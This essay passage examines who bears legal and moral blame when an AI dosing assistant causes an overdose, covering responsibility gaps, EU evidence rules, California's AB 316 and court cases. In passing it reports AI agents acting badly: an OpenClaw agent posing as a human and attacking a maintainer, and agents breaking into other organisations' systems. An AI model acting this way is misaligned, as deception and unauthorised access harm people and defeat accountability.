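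Courts can normally cross-examine people and read their e-mails, but a black box provides no such evidence. Bathaee adds that its output also reveals little about the intentions of its makers, who may not have foreseen it. In the dosing case, nobody intended the patient to receive 48 mg, so a test of intent would clear everyone involved.

Bathaee opposes compulsory transparency because he thinks it would burden new companies and might amount to a ban on systems that nobody can make transparent. He also opposes strict liability, because people who can't foresee what a system will do can't take precautions against it or decide how much financial risk to accept. He would instead keep the existing tests, to some extent, where a system assists a human decision. Where it acts autonomously, he would make liability depend on how transparent it is, what limits people placed on it and how carefully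 they monitored it.

Bathaee's argument against strict liability is too strong. The developer of the dosing assistant may not have been able to foresee an order for 48 mg for this patient, but it could foresee that some orders would be wrong. That was enough for it to measure the error rate, set an upper dose limit or buy insurance. Bathaee was also writing in 2018, and engineers can now find out much more about a model than he assumed, at least if they have access to it.

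Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out, in a white paper that a law firm summarises on Mondaq, that courts already decide cases without being able to look inside a defendant's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it even to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to people and organisations, and treat its opacity as one relevant factor among several. California's AB 316 likewise stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, warns that calling AI "unexplainable" can distort judgements about whether existing liability law is adequate. She thinks the main difficulty is that the causes of a harm are spread across many people's conduct.

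The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant take the comparison with people further in *Find the Gap* (2024). They are replying to the many writers who think that AI creates responsibility gaps because nobody fully knows or controls what it does. They argue that cognitive science has found similar limits in people, who often act without knowing why and with less control than they suppose. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, for example, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

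Vallor and Vierkant argue that people can be held responsible for their actions without having transparent control of them. Part of the purpose of holding people responsible is to help them become better agents. For Vallor and Vierkant, the real gap between people and AI systems is in vulnerability. A nurse who has to answer to an injured patient's family can feel shame or lose her job, whereas an AI system has nothing comparable at stake.

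Being unable to inspect the nurse's brain or the deleted model is not by itself a reason to give up on a verdict. But the two cases don't necessarily deserve the same treatment. Judges have long experience with people and far less with language models. The developer also chose to delete the old model, whereas nobody chose to make the nurse's brain hard to inspect.

### Three default rules

When the evidence can't settle whether the assistant had control, the judge needs a default. One option is to presume control, as courts do with adult defendants. Under the constructed prior, the assistant could have avoided 70% of comparable errors, so presuming control would be wrong for the other 30%. The assistant also can't help collect evidence about itself, whereas an accused person usually can.

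Presuming that a system is incapable makes sense for safety decisions, since a hospital should not trust it with dangerous orders until someone has shown that it can handle them. The same presumption is a poor rule for assigning blame, because if missing records automatically excused the developer's staff, the company would have an incentive not to keep any.

Both presumptions are also defective because whom they help depends on the claim being made. The engineer wants to prove the assistant's incapacity because it excuses her instructions, but the patient may want to prove it too, as evidence that the developer sold an unfit product.

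The judge can avoid this by presuming against whoever could have kept or disclosed the evidence. If the developer deleted the old version and argues that no instruction would have helped, or that the assistant was reliable, the judge assumes the opposite. This gives the developer a reason to keep records, whatever they might reveal. The presumption should apply to the company and not to the engineer, unless she decided what to delete. It should never apply to the nurse, who had no access to the model and no say over its storage.

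Whether this is fair depends partly on why the system is opaque. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, distinguishes secrecy that protects a company's property, which a court order can overcome, from complexity, which experts can explain. Some systems are also naturally opaque, and may require new forms of explanation or be unsuitable for certain decisions. It is fair for a developer to bear the consequences of its own secrecy. It is harder to hold a company to account for not giving an explanation that nobody could have given, though the judge can still examine its decision to sell such a system for prescribing drugs.

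A presumption settles who bears the loss but does not reveal what happened. Suppose developers refuse outside access in 90% of cases where the system was incapable and 85% of other cases, because they want to protect their technology either way. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then only 1.06, which would raise the judge's probability that the system was incapable from 0.72 to about 0.73. The main reason to presume against a developer that refuses is to encourage disclosure. That may justify an order to pay compensation, but it is weak support for moral blame and weaker still for a conviction.

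### The European Union's rules on evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, applies a version of this approach. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 10, the injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

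Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets and require a party to present technical material in an understandable form. Under the European Union's recitals, which explain the articles, the evidence to be disclosed includes documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. That might cover a table of past dosing errors, but it is less clear whether it covers new test runs, which produce evidence that did not exist before.

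Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals use an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. An order for twice the dose given in the assistant's own working also looks like a good candidate, though a developer would probably dispute that.

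If the defect is established and typically causes damage of this kind, the court must also presume the causal link. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under the recitals, she needn't explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

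A company that never kept logs may have nothing to disclose. The directive's recitals partly address this by treating a failure to keep legally required logs as a breach that triggers the presumption of defect. This works only where another law requires logs. The EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, but according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 regulation deferred the dates for the high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, a company that kept no logs may be better off under the directive than one that kept them and refuses to disclose them.

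The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to run tests. Individual countries can restrict or remove this defence. The nurse's failure to notice the error would not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

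None of this requires the court to decide whether the assistant could have ordered 24 mg. A random error and a consistent tendency to copy old prescriptions could both make it defective. The patient can therefore receive compensation under the directive while the question of control remains open, but a presumed defect is not evidence that the assistant was unable to order 24 mg.

### Where and when the directive applies

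The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a software update after that date can bring one under the new rules if it substantially modifies the product.

Member states have until the same day to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. By about October, Croatia had also finished, 12 other countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law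 in line with it as far as they can.

National versions also differ, even though the directive allows countries to depart from it only on certain points. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so claimants there can qualify for the presumptions more easily.

A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. In the dosing case, the hospital could then have to hand over its prescribing records even if the patient sued only the developer. If it refused, the court could impose penalties but could not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only against defendants. German courts will also be able to appoint an expert to assess a claim of secrecy, with the other parties seeing the material only through their lawyers. The expert and lawyers could then examine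 source code or training data without giving it to a competitor.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data. A company that loses money because of a faulty AI system has to rely on other law, as does anyone who wants to prove that the hospital was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, covering any type of damage and any type of victim. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

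Politicians are still arguing about the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) also notes the concern about harm that systems cause before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive may not cover such harm, since a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

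### When failing to keep or show evidence is a fault

A presumption can apply even to a company that behaved reasonably. To decide whether the company was also at fault, the judge can ask Hart's two questions about negligence: would a reasonable company have kept or shown this evidence, and could this company have done so?

For logging, the answer to both is usually yes if mistakes could seriously injure people. If each order, with the patient's record and the working, takes up 50 kilobytes, a hospital that places 1,000 orders a day would need about 18 gigabytes of storage a year, which costs very little. Medical privacy is a good reason to restrict access to the logs and eventually delete them, but it doesn't justify keeping no logs at all. The directive suggests how long is reasonable, because it gives injured people three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the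 defect and who is liable. A log deleted after 30 days will often be gone before the patient has found a lawyer. The summary on Mondaq also recommends keeping records of the limits on a system's authority, its permissions, and how staff monitored and approved its actions.

Deleting evidence is much harder to excuse once a developer knows about the harm. The developer in this case had a good reason to replace a dangerous model quickly, but it could have removed the model from every ward and kept a copy offline. If an automatic schedule had deleted the model before anyone reported the overdose, the developer would be less to blame, unless it knew that the schedule left too little time for injuries to be discovered.

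Whether a company should have inspected the system depends on what an inspection could reveal and what it would cost. A developer that hears of a serious overdose and doesn't even rerun the order has almost no excuse. But it may be reasonable not to trace the error through the model's internal computations, especially if reruns have already identified the cause and a repair has worked.

Outside investigators matter because a developer has an interest in what it finds about its own product. The developer may still refuse a particular investigator to protect patients' data or the model itself. This justification fails if the investigator accepts safeguards, such as examining the model on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality. The developer would then no longer have that risk as a reason to refuse an inspection that only it can make possible.

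Some organisations benefit from arrangements in which nobody can answer for a harm. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses "accountability sinks", systems whose structure prevents anyone from identifying a responsible person. Using published research and 27 expert interviews, the researchers compiled 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent, operating under a made-up human identity, had attacked a volunteer software maintainer who rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

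Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability while such an arrangement lasts. That may be true after the harm, but people often choose the arrangement beforehand, and a judge can find fault in that choice. The law can also discourage anonymity. Under the Product Liability Directive, if no liable company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. This rule would not help much with OpenClaw if its developers work outside any commercial activity, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed that way.

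Even a clear failure to keep records may not make a company responsible for the injury. If the hospital's only fault was to delete the log the day after the overdose, it obstructed the investigation but did not harm the patient. But if the assistant had already been making similar errors for weeks, a simple program could have found the mismatches by comparing each logged order with its working, and the hospital could have stopped the assistant before it ordered 48 mg. The failure to keep and check the logs was then one of the causes of the overdose.

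## Finding the fault of developers, deployers and users

Even if the dosing assistant could not have ordered 24 mg, an engineer could have tested it, a manager could have kept a safeguard switched on, and the nurse could have checked the dose. The developer might argue that the assistant's inability means nobody is to blame for the overdose, but it does not show that these people were unable to act. Similarly, if a car's brakes fail, the driver may be unable to stop, but the mechanic who fitted the wrong part could have fitted the right one.

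The assistant's incapacity excuses people only from particular criticisms. An engineer who could not have written a better instruction, for example, may still be to blame for releasing the assistant untested. The incapacity can even make someone's fault worse, as when a hospital knows about it and lets the assistant place orders anyway.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can usually predict how it will behave, so people can fairly blame the manufacturer for defects and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose or could predict. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does, and that blaming someone would be unjust.

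Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers can reply that they warned the army about such errors and could not control the weapon's choices, and the commanding officer can reply that the weapon picked the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

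The people in the dosing case could give similar replies. The developer could not predict this order, the hospital did not choose the figure, and the nurse did not calculate it. But we don't usually excuse people just because they could not predict or control an outcome in detail. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but we blame him because he chose to take the risk. A gap in responsibility remains only where everyone took reasonable precautions and the system still caused serious harm.

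Tracing the assistant's lack of control to earlier choices lets us assign responsibility for much of the harm, but not if nobody could have foreseen the results of those choices. *The Trouble with Tracing* (Manuel Vargas, 2005) describes Jeff, who deliberately became a jerk as a teenager to be popular. Many years later, he lays off his staff callously. He could have avoided becoming a jerk, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Similarly, an engineer who chose a training method before anyone knew that a memorised answer could override correct working is not to blame for that kind of error. Since Anthropic published its findings on answer thrashing in 2026, developers who don't test for it have been harder to excuse.

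Tracing can also lead to dozens of small choices, each reasonable. The teams that shortened the training run, trimmed the tests and simplified the order form may each have assumed that another team would catch any errors. If anyone was at fault, it was probably the company, or the executives who did not assign anyone to consider these choices together.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) tries to keep responsibility with people by denying that machines act at all. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that starts only when a human operator presses a button. Normally it builds the car its owners designed, and the operator is responsible for the result. One day a part is missing, and the robots alter the design to manage without it. Calderonio accepts that holding the operator fully responsible for the altered car may be too much. But he denies that the robots decided anything,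 because they only executed a program that made them adaptable. He argues that a machine cannot refuse to start, unlike a living creature, which can ignore a stimulus.

Even if Calderonio is right about machines, a person can start a process without being at fault for how it ends. The nurse started one when she asked for the order, but she had less influence over the 48 than the people who trained and configured the assistant. In the factory, the obvious people to examine are those who designed the robots to improvise instead of stopping. Someone else pressed the button, but that does not affect whether the designers were careless.

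### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He holds that you are morally answerable for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if you met that obligation. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, others could blame him for that disregard. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

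Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do what you had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Someone who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For a driver who has killed a child, part of the next best thing is to answer to the family.

The injured patient could therefore demand an account from the developer's engineers, the hospital's managers and the nurse. This is valuable, but Kiener explicitly means answerability, not blameworthiness. So he does not show that anyone deserves blame for a harm that everybody took care to avoid, the case that concerned Matthias and Sparrow. A long list of answerable people may also do little to help the patient. If twenty people each truthfully reply that they did their best, she still won't know who should have compared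 the orders with the working.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, base answerability on a person's earlier chance to take precautions, which narrows the list. They consider AI agents that take too many small steps for anyone to review each one, so the person in charge has to set rules in advance and inspect the results afterwards. This can go wrong in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. In the dosing case, who is answerable depends on whether nobody made a rule that orders must match the working, the software expressed the rule badly, the assistant broke it, or nobody noticed for weeks that the assistant was breaking it.

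Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if everyone took proper care, nobody deserves blame for the harm, as with many accidents, so there is no gap. If someone was careless, that person is indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a control gap, where a machine's control over its behaviour falls short of the reasons-responsive control it ought to imitate. This makes the risk of using the machine morally unacceptable. The dosing assistant has a control gap because it usually gets orders like this one wrong, even when its instructions give the answer.

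This describes the problem better than Matthias does, but it doesn't identify who should have closed the gap. The developer might have closed it by retraining the assistant, or the hospital by adding a check. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster prescribing. Even if no one is to blame for the harm, the patient has to pay for her care, which is a reason to compensate her regardless of fault.

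### A procedure by stage

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the judge a more practical way to search for fault. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, and asks three questions about each party's choices:

1. **Attribution:** was this the party's own conduct, and what did it intend, know or have reason to know?
2. **Causation:** did the conduct contribute to the harm, and was harm of this kind foreseeable?
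3. **Apportionment:** what share of the responsibility should the party bear?

The layers translate into these questions about the dosing case:

| Layer | Who usually decides | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer | Did training reward what matters to patients, or only something easier to measure? |
| Training | Developer | Were the training answers correct, and did anyone test the order as well as the working? |
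| Deployment | Hospital, and any company that adapted the assistant | Which tasks did it allow, and which safeguards did it switch on? |
| Use | Nurse | What did she ask for, and what could she reasonably check? |
| Ongoing care | Hospital and developer | Did anyone look for errors, and respond when they appeared? |

Hilbert gives a real example of a fault in the objective. A widely used type of health algorithm selected patients for extra care according to their past healthcare costs, not their needs. As a result, Black patients had less access to it than equally sick white patients. The algorithm might have predicted costs very accurately, so testing its accuracy would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

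Suppose investigators find three things about the overdose. The training data included a problem with the same weight and prescribed rate as this patient's, and somebody had stored 48 as the answer. The prescribing software could send each draft back to the assistant to check against its working, but the hospital had switched off this check because it added eight seconds to every order. The nurse gave the injection without calculating the dose herself.

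The person who typed the wrong training label, 48, may have made an ordinary slip, and large training sets always contain some errors. The developer's fault, if any, lies in how it looked for them. Verifying the stored answer to every history question would be expensive, but ordinary software can recalculate every dose in a training set within minutes. A developer that didn't do this for a product that prescribes drugs has little excuse. If the developer did run the check, but an obscure fault in the checking software let the wrong label through, it may not be to blame at all.

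The developer could still have to pay compensation. American product liability law distinguishes design defects from manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A wrong label in the training data fits this category well because the developer intended the answer to be 24. But the label also resembles a design defect because it affects every copy of the assistant, not just one item like the cracked bottle.

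The hospital had a real reason to switch off the check, which took eight seconds an order, or a little over two hours a day at 1,000 orders. But in tests of cases like this one, the check reduced the error rate from 90% to 5%. If the hospital had 20 such orders a year, it should have expected about 18 overdoses without the check and one with it. A manager who knew this and still switched off the check was reckless, and one who never tried to find out was at least careless, since nobody should switch off a safeguard without knowing what it prevents.

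The developer may share this fault. If it listed the check under "speed settings" and did not explain its purpose, the manager had less reason to expect danger. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts lawsuits over such failures to warn. It also predicts that courts will examine whether companies took reasonable care in choosing a vendor, testing the system, monitoring its outputs and maintaining human oversight. The judge can ask the hospital about each of these.

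The nurse could see that the dose was 48 mg, and perhaps also the patient's weight and the prescribed rate. Multiplying 60 by 0.4, which gives 24, is easy, so a rested nurse whose duties included checking doses was probably at fault. If the hospital had told her that the software checked every order, her reliance was reasonable, and whoever told her so after switching off the check is much more to blame than she is. The hospital also can't count the nurse as a safeguard unless it gives her time to check doses.

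Ongoing care could change all these judgements. If a pharmacist had reported two similar errors the week before, the hospital could no longer say it did not know about the danger. It could have restored the check the same day. The developer could have corrected the label and warned other hospitals, which no single hospital could do.

Hilbert's procedure works because it directs attention to particular choices, but his theory of why it works is less convincing. He argues that because people choose the objective, the data and the setting, an unbroken chain of human intention leads to every output. That is as true of the correct orders as of the wrong ones, so it can't identify a fault. The theory also misdescribes the training label, because whoever stored 48 meant to store the right answer. Morse pointed out that finding a cause for someone's behaviour does not excuse it. Similarly, finding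 a human cause for a machine's behaviour does not make anyone guilty. Fault depends on what each party knew or should have known, which Hilbert also includes.

Hilbert's example of a die illustrates this point better. Suppose a fair die does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer did not choose any particular roll, but it did choose a die that can produce such a run, so it should design against the danger or warn about it. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one chosen number. For any number, the chance in five rolls is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08%, and it rises as people keep rolling. A developer that tells a hospital only the error rate for a single order may similarly understate the danger, because at 1,000 orders a day the hospital will soon encounter even rare errors.

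Dividing the responsibility is the hardest step. Courts can assign each party a percentage according to its fault, but if several parties' choices combined to cause a single, indivisible injury, courts may hold them jointly and severally liable. The patient can then recover the full amount from any one of them, and that party must try to recover the others' shares. For long chains of suppliers, Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, where each contributor pays unless it can show that its share should be smaller. He also mentions a fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

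### Causal role is not blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) measure each cause's contribution to an outcome by its degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before a change to this cause would change the outcome. In an election that one candidate wins by six votes to five, each of her six voters scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins by eleven votes to none, five other voters would have to switch before one voter could decide the result, so each scores 1/6.

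Suppose correcting the label, leaving the check on or having the nurse calculate the dose would each have prevented the overdose. Then all three factors were necessary, and each scores 1. Now suppose the training data contained two wrong labels, either of which was enough to produce the 48. Correcting one would have made a difference only if someone had also corrected the other, so *k* is 1 and each label scores 1/2.

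These scores are not shares of responsibility. The scores of the three necessary factors add up to 3, so a court can't use them to divide the damages. The scores don't measure blame either, since the nurse who trusted a false assurance and the manager who knowingly disabled the check both score 1. If a developer makes the same labelling mistake twice, the score for each mistake is halved, although the developer was more careless. Beckers's two assassins, whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment, score 1/2 each, but neither is only half as guilty as an assassin working alone.

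Chockler and Halpern recognise this and define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believes. Suppose the nurse thinks that one order in 1,000 is wrong, and that her check would catch any error. Her degree of blame for not checking is then 0.001. The manager knows that the check would prevent an overdose in about 85% of orders like this one, so his degree of blame for disabling it for such an order is about 0.85. These results are closer to the ordinary view of the nurse and the manager. But the measure still leaves out whether they had a duty to check and a fair opportunity to do so. It also leaves out whether they should have known more than they did, so a manager who deliberately avoids learning about the error rate would score close to zero.

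### What courts have decided

Courts and tribunals have so far refused to treat an AI system as a separate party that can be held responsible. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page supplied it.

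In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company for negligence, wrongful death and product liability after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI and killed himself. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and its outputs were protected speech. In 2025 Judge Conway let the main claims proceed, and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the outputs were speech. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that she focused on how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it could have foreseen that users would become dependent on it. She did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious. Google also remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed technology while knowing the risks. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations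 were true.

Hilbert cites *Garcia* and three other American cases as evidence that courts are converging on holding AI companies accountable:

- In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that videos chosen by TikTok's algorithm were the company's own expression, so the law that protects websites from liability for their users' content did not apply.
- In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that a company's screening software discriminated against him. Hilbert describes the company as having been held liable. But Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the court only let him proceed on the theory that the software's vendor was the employers' agent.
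- In *K.G.M. v Meta Platforms*, a jury awarded compensation and punitive damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube.

Only *K.G.M.* reached a verdict, and it concerned social media, not a language model. In the other three cases, courts let the claims continue, which requires much less evidence than winning. These decisions show that companies can't easily have such cases dismissed at the start. Courts have yet to decide how much care a developer must take to prevent a language model's errors.

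The agency argument in *Mobley* is also narrower than it sounds, because the alleged agent was Workday, the company, not its program. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A hospital therefore can't claim that its AI assistant exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can when an employee does something unrelated to the job.

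### California's statute and the proposed federal laws

California has written the tribunal's conclusion in *Moffatt* into a statute. AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, so the legislature was mainly acting to prevent it from succeeding in future.

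Under the statute, the plaintiff must still prove her claim, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen, and other people's fault. Business groups had feared that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, but the final version expressly allows it. In a California version of the dosing case, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the assistant chose 48 on its own. But it could argue that the developer hid the error rate, and the developer could argue that the hospital switched off the check. Evidence about the assistant's incapacity would still matter, because that incapacity affects what the hospital and the developer could have foreseen and prevented.

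On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on computer hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal.

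The bill would fill a gap in hacking laws, which generally require proof that someone broke in intentionally or knowingly. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. But the bill's "had reason to know" standard is close to negligence, which is a low threshold for sending someone to prison. Experts at a panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

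The bill would not help the injured patient, because her case does not involve hacking. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would be more useful to her because it would classify AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

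Other litigants are relying on existing law. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law after the company's agents broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

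Some developers use contracts to pass the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term might decide whether the hospital or the developer ultimately pays. But it would not bind the patient, who never agreed to it, and it can't remove a careless developer's fault.

### Attribution and animal law

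Gervais and Nay want courts to treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a person. They separate three issues that people often confuse. Status concerns whether the system has rights or moral agency. Attribution concerns which person or organisation the law treats as having done what the system did. Governance concerns insurance, regulation and other ways of managing the risk. A court can treat the assistant's order as the hospital's without deciding the assistant's status, just as it treats an employee's work as the employer's.

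They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- *Autonomy:* how far its behaviour went beyond what people told it to do.
- *Persistence:* whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles. In the authors' own experiment, AI agents never drifted from their assigned goal in 50 trials in which one failure followed another.
- *Reliance:* whether its makers designed it to win users' trust.
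- *Opacity:* whether anyone can explain what it did.
- *Context:* whether people use it in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable users.

As the law firm Jones Walker notes, these factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test. They would be most useful for an agent that keeps trying to get into a computer system after several failures. The dosing assistant showed little autonomy or persistence when it wrote one wrong number, but hospitals are high-risk settings, nurses rely on it, and its errors are hard to explain. Three of the five factors therefore favour calling the overdose intentional, although nobody intended it. Opacity and risk are good reasons to require more care, or to draw conclusions against a company that hides evidence, but they are not evidence of intention. The patient can rely on negligence or product liability, neither of which requires intention.

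Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, take medieval English animal law as their model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be made to answer for them:

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
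| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create other agents without oversight |

Weinstock compares AI systems to animals. Owners would be responsible for Pomeranians and, under stricter regulation, for pit bulls. Society would mostly tolerate foxes, and regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that identify a system's owner and permissions. If nobody can trace a system to a person, he would consider making the system itself liable, as a corporation is, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

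The dosing assistant is clearly a pit bull, so the hospital and perhaps the developer would answer for it. The scheme is useful for deciding in advance who must register, insure or supervise a system. It is less useful after an accident, because a dog usually has one owner, while the assistant has a developer that trained it and a hospital that keeps it. The scheme also counts a system as domesticated if it responds to its user, but a system with a known owner can still respond badly, as the assistant does when it fails to follow an instruction to write 24. The judge still needs the stage-by-stage questions to decide whether the developer or the hospital was careless.

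A simpler measure would help with all of these approaches. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that organisations record before deployment who is responsible for a system's design, data, testing, approval, operation and incident response. If the hospital had named one person who had to approve any change to the safeguards, the judge would know whom to ask about the disabled check.

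### Whether blaming the AI lets companies off

Jurors and the public may blame an AI system even where the law stops the company from doing so. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies that tested this. Participants read about sex discrimination in hiring decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible when an algorithm had made the decisions. The main reason seemed to be that they thought the algorithm less likely to have a prejudiced motive. The effect may be weaker for an accidental overdose, since people don't usually suspect a bad motive there.

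*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment with actual punishments. People who had delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily than those who had delegated it to another person. If managers expect this, they have a reason to give unpleasant decisions to machines even where people would decide better.

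How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. In three studies for *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI system more if they thought of it as having a humanlike mind. When participants had to divide the blame among the parties, those who blamed the AI more blamed the company less, but when they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. The company's smaller share may therefore partly reflect having a fixed total to divide, rather than a belief that the company was less at fault.

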